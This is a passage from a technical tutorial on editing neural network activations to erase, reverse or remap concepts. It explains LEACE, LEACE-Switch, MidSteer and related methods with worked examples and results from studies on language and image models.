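Guardedness in this sense is slightly weaker than it sounds, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. For example, toxic scores of −1, −1 and 2 and civil scores of 1, 1 and −2 both have a mean of zero, so a logistic regression trained on them learns to output a constant. But the rule "civil if the score is above zero" is right four times out of six. A well-chosen threshold can still partly separate two classes that have equal means but differently shaped distributions.

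### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Many edits satisfy the theorem, including the one that sends every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes activations least. It looks for a matrix P and a vector b that

minimize the average of ‖Ph + b − h‖², subject to Cov(Ph + b, z) = 0

The covariance after the edit is Pc, so the constraint requires only that Pc = 0. This determines which direction P removes, but not where P maps the activations. The best b leaves the overall mean μ unchanged, because any shift in the mean would add its squared length to the objective.

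Whitening makes it easy to find P:

1. Subtract μ from the activation and multiply by W = Σ^(−½). In the new coordinates every direction has variance 1, and no two perpendicular directions correlate.
2. Compute Wc, the covariance with the label in these coordinates, and scale it to a unit vector u. Only the component along u correlates with the label.
3. Remove that component by an ordinary perpendicular projection.
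4. Multiply by W⁻¹ to undo the whitening, and add μ back.

The four steps together give

h′ = h − W⁻¹uuᵀW(h − μ)

with a pseudoinverse in place of W⁻¹ if Σ has no inverse.

No edit that meets the constraint has a smaller average squared change than P. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and its edited version is a weighted sum of them with different weights. Since the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, the average squared change in the original coordinate is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. The constraint forces the edited weight on u to be zero. Keeping all the other weights the same adds nothing to the sum, so the change is as small as possible. This holds for each original coordinate separately, so the same P is best even when some coordinates matter more than others.

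In the example, whitening turns the activation (3,2) into (1.94,0.94), and u is (0.97,−0.26). Removing the component along u leaves (0.37,1.37), and undoing the whitening gives (1,2). LEACE maps any activation (x₁,x₂) in the example to (x₂/2,x₂), while plain projection along the difference of means maps it to (0,x₂).

Both edits make the class means equal, but plain projection changes the activations more. It sets x₁ to zero, so its mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 2. LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that can be linearly predicted from x₂. The best such prediction is x₂/2, where the coefficient is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂. This prediction has a variance of 0.5 and no covariance with toxicity, because x₂ has none. LEACE therefore removes only the rest of x₁, for a mean squared change of 1.5. After the edit, x₁ also still rises and falls with x₂,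 as it does in the ordinary activations that later layers receive.

For two classes the formula shortens to

h′ = h − [a·(h − μ) / a·c] c, with a = Σ⁻¹c

The vector a points along Fisher's discriminant, and c points along the difference of means. LEACE measures an activation along a and moves it along c. In the example, a is parallel to (2,−1), the direction that INLP would project out.

When a and c point in different directions, the projection is oblique, so it moves activations to the target surface by a longer route than a perpendicular projection would. It can also lengthen them, which a perpendicular projection to zero never does. For instance, the activation (0,2) becomes (1,2). When Belrose and colleagues edited every layer of a model, the activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending the oblique matrix with a perpendicular one until the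 total variance was no larger than before. The blend still guards the concept because it sends c to zero.

LEACE reduces to plain projection, h − (h·v)v, when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance and the direction v has length 1, because W is then also the identity. Gaintseva and colleagues prove this, along with a matching result for a reflecting version. The covariance doesn't have to be the identity for plain projection to be the smallest edit that erases the concept. With zero mean and a unit-length v, it is enough that the score along v doesn't correlate with anything at right angles to v.

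If the labels are known, erasure can change the activations even less. Belrose and colleagues show that the smallest possible edit then adds a different vector to each class's activations, moving the class's mean onto the overall mean. In the example, this adds (−1,0) to every toxic activation and (1,0) to every civil one, for a mean squared change of 1.

### How much LEACE saves in practice

LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP when a concept has many classes. Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech, with 18 possible tags, from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 coordinates per activation. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

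They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several models, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edit at the first layer, apply it, and then fit the next layer's edit on the resulting activations. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes what later layers receive. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

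| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Perpendicular projection | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

Predicting each token from its frequency alone gives an error of 2.90 on the LLaMA data and 2.66 on the Pythia data. Perpendicular projection raised the error of every model in the table above these baselines. Anyone using only this projection would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of whitening, though, because the perpendicular version also left out the term that preserves the mean.

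Erasure did less damage in a test on biographies. After LEACE erased gender from BERT's final activations, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap in how well the classifier recognized men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Erasing gender from the activations as a whole had not removed everything that correlates with gender within each profession.

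### What nonlinear classifiers can still read

A nonlinear classifier can sometimes separate two classes even when their means are equal. Suppose the toxic activations are (1,1) and (−1,−1), and the civil ones are (1,−1) and (−1,1). Both classes have mean (0,0), so LEACE would change nothing. But a nonlinear classifier could use the product of the coordinates, which is 1 for toxic activations and −1 for civil ones.

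Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased concepts from real data. In the test on word vectors, INLP cut linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same with image models. They erased attributes such as smiling from four models' activations on celebrity photographs, testing 85 pairs of an attribute to erase and an attribute to keep. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, the four models' average AUROCs on new photographs ranged from 0.538 to 0.554 for linear classifiers and from 0.863 to 0.903 for neural networks.

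The linear scores are above 0.5 because the theorem covers only the data used to fit the edit. On that data a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 every time. On new data a difference between the means remains, and its squared length in whitened coordinates grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples. This is a serious problem for steering, where people often have a few hundred examples and thousands of coordinates. A test on the fitting data would show perfect erasure whether or not the edit works on new prompts.

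One response is to project with a nonlinear classifier. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander et al., 2023) trains a neural network to detect the concept, then moves each activation to the decision boundary of a linear approximation of the network. The approximation depends on the activation, so different activations move in different directions. It then repeats the process with a new network. Unlike INLP, the method doesn't remove a dimension in each round.

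Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept the way a cipher encodes a message.

How much this matters for steering is unclear. The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so they could use information that a linear classifier can't read. But the language model may never compute the same function as a neural network trained specifically to find gender. The only way to find out is to measure the model's behavior after the edit, which a later section covers.

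### Leakage within groups

Even a linear classifier can sometimes recover an erased concept within a single group. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could be unrecoverable across a whole dataset of biographies but still recoverable among the nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

He and colleagues proved that the problem is unavoidable in a common situation. Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital wants to share a model's activations so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without revealing which patients have had a chest tube, the usual treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

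A linear score might average 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for all other images, whether or not there is a tube, so it adds no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. But its average is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without, and linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. To make them equal, an edit must either make the score useless for the diagnosis or separate images with and without a tube that have the same diagnosis, for example by lowering the scores of those with one. In the second case, a linear classifier given the diagnosis can detect the tube from that difference.

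So whenever a concept and a task are associated, no edit can guard the concept both overall and within each task group while keeping a linear signal for the task. He and colleagues therefore built a variant, task-conditional LEACE, that removes the covariance with the concept within each group but keeps the association between groups. It removes at most two directions and needs no labels after fitting. The table gives AUROCs on new X-rays.

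| What the classifier detects | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, with diagnosis known (best classifier) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, with diagnosis known (linear) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung (linear) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed the usual check, as a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. But tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear detection of collapsed lungs became much worse, mostly for treated patients. The linear AUROC for distinguishing treated patients' images from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube dropped from 0.949 to 0.614, while for untreated patients it dropped from 0.886 to 0.808.

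Some of the linear leakage could come from fitting the edit on one set of patients and testing it on another. To check, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same activations they then attacked. A linear classifier given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The conflict itself therefore causes a modest amount of leakage, and much of the 0.771 comes from using nonlinear classifiers.

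The study has only one medical example, and few patients in it had a tube without a collapsed lung. On the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, the task-conditional version's advantage was not statistically significant in the study's own test.

Using the labels at the time of the edit can make the sensitive label easier to detect. He et al. also tested a method for medical images that subtracts the prediction of a regression on the sensitive label, which is essentially the labeled edit from earlier in this section. After this edit, a neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes within diagnosis groups was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with the unedited activations. The subtraction shifts the activations of every image with a tube by the same amount, which includes the part of the average difference that was due to the diagnosis, so it adds information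 about the label to activations that showed it less clearly before.

The same proof applies to a language model. If most toxic training examples are about politics, then an edit that removes all linear information about toxicity across the full set of prompts, but keeps some about politics, must leave some linear information about toxicity within the political prompts, the non-political prompts, or both.

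### Keeping the task while erasing the concept

Erasing toxicity in that case may also damage the model's grasp of politics. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to prevent this. If t is the covariance between the activations and the task label, their method, SPLINCE, requires

Pc = 0 and Pt = t

and makes the smallest edit that satisfies both. It has a solution unless c and t are parallel, in which case the linear signals for the concept and the task are the same and no linear edit can separate them.

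Suppose that in the example the covariance between x and the task is t = (0.4,0.4). LEACE changes it to (0.2,0.4), and plain projection changes it to (0,0.4). SPLINCE has to map (1,0) to zero and leave (1,1) unchanged, and the only matrix that does both maps (x₁,x₂) to (x₂,x₂). Preserving the covariance with the task raises the mean squared change from 1.5 for LEACE to 2.

SPLINCE helps less if someone retrains the model that reads the activations. LEACE's output (x₂/2, x₂) and SPLINCE's output (x₂, x₂) both depend only on x₂, so a linear model that learns new weights can make the same predictions from either. Holstege and colleagues prove this in general for linear models trained without regularization (a penalty that favors small weights). In the X-ray study, SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

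In steering, though, nobody retrains the later layers. If a later layer computes x₁ + x₂, the result is 1.5x₂ after LEACE and 2x₂ after SPLINCE, and only the SPLINCE result has the original covariance of 0.8 with the task.

SPLINCE protects only the task the user specifies. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how erasing one concept affects others. They record how much better a classifier predicts one concept than a constant guess does, before and after erasing another concept with LEACE. Interference is the fraction of this advantage that is lost, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.10 gives an interference of 0.75. They then train a transformation that separates the two concepts before erasure. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points across datasets and erasure methods, with about the same leakage.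 Because the transformation changes the activations before the projection does, the total edit is no longer the smallest possible.

### Where to put the score

Projection gives every activation the same score, usually zero. This makes sense only if a score of zero means that the concept is absent. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, zero often doesn't mean that, because activations typically lie far from zero and most behaviors have some normal level other than "none".

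Suppose civil activations have an average toxicity score of 47 and toxic ones 53, both with a standard deviation of 2. Projecting to zero erases the difference, but it also puts every activation more than 23 standard deviations below either average. This is far outside the range the model normally produces, and the later layers were not trained on such inputs.

The affine correction picks a reference activation h₀ and gives every activation the score of that reference:

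h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h₀·v)v

This is the general formula from the first section with an edit strength β of 1 and the boundary m set to h₀·v. If h₀ is the mean of the civil examples, every score becomes 47. LEACE uses the overall mean, which gives 50 if the two classes are equally common and the score doesn't correlate with anything else. 47 is the more natural choice for suppressing toxicity, since 50 is halfway between the civil and toxic averages.

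Linear tests of erasure can't detect a bad reference. The versions with scores of 0, 47 and 50 differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect covariances, so all three hide the concept from linear predictors equally well. The text the model writes can still differ a great deal between them. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that one recurrent language model wrote nonsense after projection to zero and coherent text after projection to a reference. It also reports that in preliminary tests, LEACE often controlled behavior less well than the simpler corrected projection. LEACE makes the smallest average change that hides a concept from linear predictors, which is a different goal from getting a model to behave in a particular way.

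Ordinary projection also removes a direction entirely or leaves it alone. Conceptors, which Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied to language models, scale each direction by a factor between 0 and 1. They start from R, the average of hhᵀ over activations that show the concept, and compute

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

If the activations have a mean square of λ along one of R's principal directions, C multiplies that component by λ/(λ + α⁻²), where α is a setting called the aperture. At α = 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments, a component with a mean square of 900 keeps 90% of its size, one with 100 keeps half, and one with 1 keeps about 1%.

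Multiplying activations by the conceptor C pulls them toward the concept, and multiplying by I − C softly removes it. Postmus and Abreu tested only multiplication by C, on two models from 2021 and 2022. With the best settings for each method, GPT-J produced the opposite of a word 52% of the time with a conceptor and 31% of the time with mean-centered addition. The conceptor formula measures activations from zero, so it has the same baseline problem as plain projection. Subtracting the mean first raised accuracy at naming capital cities with a conceptor from 82% to 85%.

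## Reversing a concept by reflection

Reflection subtracts an activation's component along the concept direction twice, so a toxicity score of 4 becomes −4. A classifier retrained on the edited activations would detect toxicity as easily as before, but the model's later layers are not retrained, so they may process a reflected toxic activation as a civil one.

### The Householder reflection

If the boundary is at zero, the edit is a Householder reflection, named after Alston Householder, who used it in 1958 to solve systems of linear equations:

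h′ = h − 2(h·v)v = (I − 2vvᵀ)h

Here I is the identity matrix. The reflection leaves activations at right angles to v unchanged, and these form the mirror. The calculation takes one dot product and one subtraction, so for activations with 4,096 coordinates it uses the 4,096 numbers in v instead of a matrix with 16.8 million entries.

A Householder reflection preserves the distance between any two activations, so a cluster of activations keeps its shape but becomes its mirror image. No single rotation can match the reflection on every activation, although two reflections in a row make a rotation.

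Reflecting about zero causes the same problem as projecting to zero. In the previous section's example, a Householder reflection changes the civil and toxic averages from 47 and 53 to −47 and −53. This reverses their order, but it also moves both groups about 50 standard deviations from where they started. Reflecting about 50 instead swaps the two averages, giving 53 for the civil group and 47 for the toxic one.

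### Flipping only the unwanted signs

One early use of reflection was to test whether a model uses the information that a classifier can read from its activations. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*, introduced a method for this called AlterRep. It starts from INLP, the procedure in the previous section that trains one linear classifier after another. The classifiers' directions w₁ to w₈ are at right angles to one another, so an activation splits into eight components and a remainder that none of the classifiers can read:

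h = r + ρ₁w₁ + … + ρ₈w₈

AlterRep flips a component only if its sign is wrong. It replaces each score ρ with α∣ρ∣ to make the concept present, or with −α∣ρ∣ to make it absent. With α = 1, the flipped components are exact mirror images of the originals. The main experiments used α = 4.

For example, suppose two classifiers give scores of 3 and −1, and both should be positive. AlterRep with α = 1 changes the scores to 3 and 1, while reflecting both components would change them to −3 and 1. With α = 4, AlterRep changes them to 12 and 4. All the original classifiers' scores have the desired sign after the edit, whatever their signs were before. AlterRep therefore avoids the problem in the first section's example, where reflection made a civil activation toxic.

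The experiment tested subject-verb agreement. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is", because its subject is "skater". The word "officers" is closer to the blank, but it belongs to the relative clause "the officers love", which ends before the blank. A model that follows English grammar has to track where the clause ends. If an edit makes the activation at the blank resemble one from inside the clause, such a model should tend to choose "are".

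Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues tested this on BERT, which fills in missing words. They trained the classifiers on artificial sentences with five kinds of relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, to keep information about singular and plural out of the directions. The same words appeared both inside and outside relative clauses. For instance, "book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

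The test sentences had one singular and one plural noun. Before any edit, BERT gave the wrong verb an average probability of 8%, counting only "is" and "are". Editing the activation toward "inside" raised this by up to 14 percentage points. Editing it toward "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but BERT had made few mistakes to correct. In the sentences BERT had got wrong, the edit toward "outside" lowered the wrong verb's probability by up to 16 points.

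Flipping a concept is a stronger test than erasing it. Erasure might cause errors by damaging the activation, but damage can't easily explain why errors rise with an edit in one direction and fall with an edit in the other. The controls also support the grammatical explanation. Editing along random directions produced small changes that didn't fit the predictions, and the real edit had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both were plural. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on the others, though less well.

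Linear classifiers could tell inside from outside with more than 90% accuracy at every layer, but the edits changed BERT's choice of verb as predicted only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8 of 12. At the other layers, the model didn't seem to use the information the classifiers found. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the later layers may use the concept nonlinearly.

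Larger values of α weren't always better. At α = 8, and less so at α = 6, errors also rose in the control sentences, which suggests that the edit had begun to damage the model more generally.

### The smallest edit that reverses a concept

AlterRep guarantees what its classifiers will answer but doesn't try to keep the edit small. LEACE-Switch, which Gaintseva and colleagues derived from LEACE, finds the smallest affine edit that reverses a concept. It looks for a matrix A and a vector b that

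minimize the average of ‖Ah + b − h‖², subject to Cov(Ah + b, z) = −Cov(h, z)

where z is the toxicity label, as for LEACE. The constraint reverses the gap between the class means and keeps its size. Put differently, the edited activations must have the same covariance with the label "civil" as the original ones had with the label "toxic".

The solution is the LEACE formula with a factor of 2:

h′ = h − 2W⁻¹uuᵀW(h − μ)

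The symbols mean the same as before, so LEACE-Switch whitens the activation, applies a Householder reflection along u, and undoes the whitening.

The argument that this edit is the smallest is the same as for LEACE, except that the weight on u must change to its negative instead of zero, which is twice as far. The average squared change is therefore exactly four times that for LEACE.

For two classes, the formula shortens to

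h′ = h − 2[a·(h − μ) / a·c] c, with a = Σ⁻¹c

Like LEACE, this edit measures an activation along the direction a and moves it along the direction c, so activations usually don't cross the mirror at a right angle.

In the previous section's two-coordinate example, the class means are (1,0) and (−1,0), each coordinate has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. LEACE-Switch moves each activation twice as far as LEACE does, mapping (x₁,x₂) to (x₂ − x₁,x₂), so the mean squared change is 6 instead of 1.5. Plain reflection along the difference of means maps (x₁,x₂) to (−x₁,x₂), for a mean squared change of 8. Both kinds of reflection exchange the class means.

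LEACE-Switch reduces to plain reflection when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, because whitening then changes nothing and u equals v. The weaker condition that was enough for projection also works here. The two edits differ in the example because x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

### What each reflection preserves

LEACE-Switch preserves the covariance matrix of the data it is fitted on. Whitened activations have the identity matrix I as their covariance. After the reflection H = I − 2uuᵀ, their covariance is HIHᵀ, which equals I because H is symmetric and its own inverse. Undoing the whitening then gives W⁻¹IW⁻¹ = Σ, the original covariance matrix.

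In the example, x₂ − x₁ has a variance of 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and its covariance with x₂ is 2 − 1 = 1, just as for x₁. Plain reflection changes the covariance to −1, so x₁ tends to fall as x₂ rises. The later layers were trained on activations in which the two tend to rise together.

Plain reflection about zero preserves every activation's length, while LEACE-Switch preserves only the average squared length. LEACE-Switch does preserve each activation's distance from the mean in whitened coordinates, which measures how unusual the activation is given the variances and correlations in the data. The table compares the two edits on one activation from the example.

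| Edit | (3,2) becomes | Length | Whitened distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3,2) | 3.61 | 2.16 |
| Plain reflection | (−3,2) | 3.61 | 3.56 |
| LEACE-Switch | (−1,2) | 2.24 | 2.16 |

Preserving the covariance also helps to exchange the classes. If both classes in the example are Gaussian with the same covariance, LEACE-Switch maps each class's distribution exactly onto the other's. It preserves the total covariance, and reversing the gap between the means doesn't change the gap's contribution to that total, so the covariance within each class stays the same too. Plain reflection also swaps the means, but it reverses the correlation within each class.

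A classifier that isn't retrained can therefore respond differently to the two edits. In the example, the best linear classifier labels 92% of toxic activations as toxic before any edit. After LEACE-Switch, it labels 8% of them as toxic, the same share as for ordinary civil activations. After plain reflection, it labels 26% of them as toxic, so a later layer that worked like this classifier would still detect about a quarter of the toxic activations.

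The drawback is having to estimate Σ. Gaintseva and colleagues did this with 50,000 general prompts, which took less than half an hour for a model with 14 billion parameters. They used another 1,000 prompts for each concept's covariance. In a test on Llama 2, using more than about 5,000 general prompts made little difference. These prompts don't need labels, so a shortage of labeled examples affects only the estimate of c.

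### When one class is larger than the other

Reflection can reverse the gap between two class means without exchanging the means. Suppose that 10% of activations are toxic, all with a score of 10, and the rest are civil, all with a score of 0. The overall mean is 1, so reflecting about it sends the toxic activations to −8 and the civil ones to 2. The gap changes from 10 to −10, as the constraint requires, but the toxic activations now score far below anything in the original data, and the civil ones have moved only a fifth of the way to the old toxic score.

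Exchanging the classes requires reflecting about 5, halfway between them. LEACE-Switch doesn't use this boundary because it requires a larger edit. Every activation would move by 10, for a mean squared change of 100. Reflecting about the mean moves 10% of the activations by 18 and 90% by 2, for a mean squared change of 36. The difference of 64 comes from shifting the overall mean from 1 to 9.

The problem gets worse for rare concepts. If only 1% of the activations used to fit the edit were toxic, reflection about the mean would send them to −9.8 and the civil ones to 0.2. That may be acceptable if the main goal is to leave civil activations alone, but later layers may never have received a score that low. Fitting the edit on equal numbers of toxic and civil examples avoids the problem, as does setting the boundary to the midpoint by hand. The share of toxic prompts the model receives later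 doesn't affect μ, which comes from the fitting data.

### Mapping one concept to another without the reverse

Even with equal classes, LEACE-Switch works in both directions. Someone who wants a model to produce motorcycles instead of horses probably still wants requests for motorcycles to produce motorcycles, but a reflection turns those into horses. The theorem also assumes that the label divides all the data into two groups, which fails for horses and motorcycles because other things, such as cows, are neither.

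Gaintseva and colleagues therefore developed MidSteer, short for minimal disturbance concept steering. It uses two labels, z₁ for the source concept and z₂ for the target, and again makes the smallest affine edit that satisfies a constraint:

Cov(Ah + b, z₁) = Cov(h, z₂)

After the edit, activations must vary with "horse" the way they used to vary with "motorcycle". If c₁ and c₂ are the two original covariances and a₁ = Σ⁻¹c₁, the solution for one pair of concepts is

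h′ = h + [a₁·(h − μ) / a₁·c₁] (c₂ − c₁)

The fraction is the activation's horse score, and the edit moves the activation from horse toward motorcycle in proportion to that score. MidSteer can also map several source concepts to several targets at once, as long as no source's covariance is a combination of the other sources' covariances.

Suppose the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, horses average (2,0), motorcycles average (0,2), and each makes up a tenth of the data. The covariances are then c₁ = (0.2,0) and c₂ = (0,0.2). Reflection along the line between horses and motorcycles maps (x₁,x₂) to (x₂,x₁), while MidSteer maps it to (0,x₁ + x₂).

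| Edit | Horse (2,0) | Motorcycle (0,2) | Cow (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | (0,2) | (2,0) | (0,1) |
| MidSteer | (0,2) | (0,2) | (0,1) |

MidSteer leaves the motorcycle unchanged because its horse score is zero. The constraint doesn't guarantee this. A motorcycle with a horse score below the average would have a negative fraction in the formula and would move toward horse. If the data contained only horses and motorcycles, c₂ would equal −c₁ and MidSteer would become LEACE-Switch, which swaps the two concepts in both directions. If the target label is constant, c₂ is zero and MidSteer becomes LEACE.

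In this example, the cow has half the horse's score, perhaps because both are large farm animals. Both edits therefore move the cow halfway to where a full motorcycle would be, although neither uses information about cows.

### Horses, motorcycles and cows

Gaintseva and colleagues tested all three edits on the outputs of the cross-attention layers in SDXL, an image generator. These layers bring information from the text prompt into the image. For each concept, the researchers generated ten images from each of 80 prompt templates. They then used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well the images matched each concept. Higher scores mean a better match.

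Plain reflection and LEACE-Switch fully switch the concept at strength 2. MidSteer does so at strength 1 because its formula already includes the whole step from the source concept to the target.

| Edit at full switch | Horse prompts: horse score | Horse prompts: motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts: horse score | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
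| Plain reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. The two reflections also turned motorcycles into horses, and MidSteer didn't.

LEACE-Switch changed images of unrelated animals almost as little as MidSteer did, so MidSteer's main addition was the one-way mapping. Gaintseva and colleagues compared the edited images with the originals using FID, a distance between two sets of images. For cows, the distance was 42.7 with plain reflection, 25.2 with LEACE-Switch and 23.9 with MidSteer. The pattern was the same for pigs and dogs, but plain reflection changed pictures of legislators the least.

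Stronger edits turned cows into motorcycles as well. The next table gives the cow score for cow prompts, which was 72.7 without an edit. Its columns are multiples of each method's full-switch strength, so "2 times" means strength 4 for the reflections and strength 2 for MidSteer.

| Edit | Full switch | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reflection | 70.9 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
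| LEACE-Switch | 72.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 54.4 |
| MidSteer | 72.2 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 55.1 |

LEACE-Switch and MidSteer are almost identical here. Comparing them at the same nominal strength instead would make MidSteer seem to do much more damage to cows, but only because each unit of its strength is a larger step.

The one-way mapping also worked in text. Gaintseva and colleagues applied the edits to the attention outputs of Llama-2-7B-chat, and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for each concept from 0 to 10. At strength 3, prompts about motorcycles averaged 9.8 for motorcycles with MidSteer, 4.4 with plain reflection and 3.4 with LEACE-Switch, compared with 9.7 without an edit. When the edit was meant to turn dogs into cats, prompts about cats averaged 9.7 for cats with MidSteer, 1.7 with plain reflection and 2.3 with LEACE-Switch. In a separate example, Qwen2.5-14B was prompted for a short story about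 a motorcycle but wrote about an old stallion under plain reflection.

A full switch wasn't always strong enough in text. MidSteer at strength 1 had almost no effect on Llama 2's stories about horses, which still scored 9.7 for horses. The score fell to 1.2 at strength 2 and 0.1 at strength 3. This may be because the edits applied only to what the attention modules add to the residual stream. If the stream already has a horse score of 10 and an attention module adds 2, reversing the module's output lowers the total only from 12 to 8, which still indicates a horse.

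Higher strengths had side effects similar to those in images. Using MidSteer at strength 5 to turn chihuahuas into muffins also lowered the dog score for prompts about dogs in general from 9.7 to 3.7 and raised their muffin score from 0 to 3.1.

### Toxicity and helpfulness

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. They gave the model fairly toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that often lead to toxic continuations. Separate models scored the toxicity and helpfulness of the output. A language model also rated from 0 to 10 how well the edited model still wrote about four unrelated concepts (sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics).

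| Edit | Strength | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .371 | .117 | 8.46 |
| Plain reflection | 3 | .369 | .102 | 8.45 |
| Plain reflection | 5 | .380 | .029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 3 | .344 | .117 | 8.47 |
| LEACE-Switch | 5 | .346 | .116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 3 | .309 | .117 | 8.50 |
| MidSteer | 5 | .281 | .117 | 8.48 |

At strength 5, plain reflection slightly increased toxicity and badly damaged the rest of the model's writing. LEACE-Switch reduced toxicity a little and MidSteer reduced it by about a quarter, and neither measurably harmed the unrelated concepts. The edits were meant to turn toxicity into helpfulness, but none of them made the model more helpful.

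All the strengths in the table go beyond a full switch. At strength 5, a reflection moves an activation to the other side of the boundary, four times as far from it as before, so plain reflection no longer preserves length. With the boundary at zero, it would send (4,3) to (−16,3), which is more than three times as long. At a full switch, where the theorems about reversing or replacing a concept apply, toxicity was .368 with plain reflection, .371 with LEACE-Switch and .388 with MidSteer. None of these is clearly better than .371.

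The collapse under plain reflection may be due as much to the boundary as to whitening. Plain reflection measures scores from zero, while LEACE-Switch and MidSteer measure them from the mean. If typical activations have a score of 50 along the direction, plain reflection at strength 5 moves them to −200, while the other two edits leave the average where it was. A version of plain reflection that subtracts the mean first would show how much of the damage comes from each cause, but the experiment didn't include one.

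As with the cows, the same strength means different amounts of switching for LEACE-Switch and MidSteer. Strength 5 is five times a full switch for MidSteer but only two and a half times for LEACE-Switch. At twice a full switch, toxicity was .339 with LEACE-Switch and .343 with MidSteer. MidSteer's lead at strength 5 may therefore come from making a larger change, and LEACE-Switch might have caught up at strength 10, where it would also be at five times a full switch. The scores are also somewhat noisy. As MidSteer's strength increased from 1 to 5, toxicity went from .388 to .343, .309, .330 and .281.

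On Qwen2.5-14B, MidSteer had no advantage in reducing toxicity. The unedited model scored .265. At strength 5, plain reflection lowered this to .239, LEACE-Switch to .244 and MidSteer to .256. Plain reflection again reduced helpfulness sharply, from .081 to .031, and worsened the model's writing about unrelated concepts.

MidSteer turned violence into peace in SDXL better than plain reflection or LEACE-Switch did. At strength 5, all three edits lowered the violence score of images for violent prompts from 61.1 to between 51.9 and 52.8, but the peace score rose from 48.0 to 73.5 with MidSteer, compared with 64.3 with plain reflection and 56.9 with LEACE-Switch. For peaceful prompts, plain reflection and LEACE-Switch lowered the peace score from 54.9 to about 48, while MidSteer raised it to 65.0. MidSteer also made pictures of anger more peaceful than the other edits did, an unrequested change.

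These experiments used old language models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. A newer model might need a stronger or weaker edit, or respond differently to the same one.

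## Rotating activations and the question of their length

A reflection about zero and a rotation both keep an activation's length, but a rotation has an adjustable angle. Several methods since 2024 rotate activations on the theory that an activation's direction represents concepts and that changing its length only does damage. The first claim has much better evidence than the second.

### Two reflections make a rotation

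In a plane, a vector's direction can be given by an angle t. Reflecting the vector across a line at angle a changes t to 2a − t. Reflecting the result across a second line at angle b gives 2b − (2a − t), which equals t + 2(b − a). The two reflections therefore rotate every vector by twice the angle from the first line to the second.

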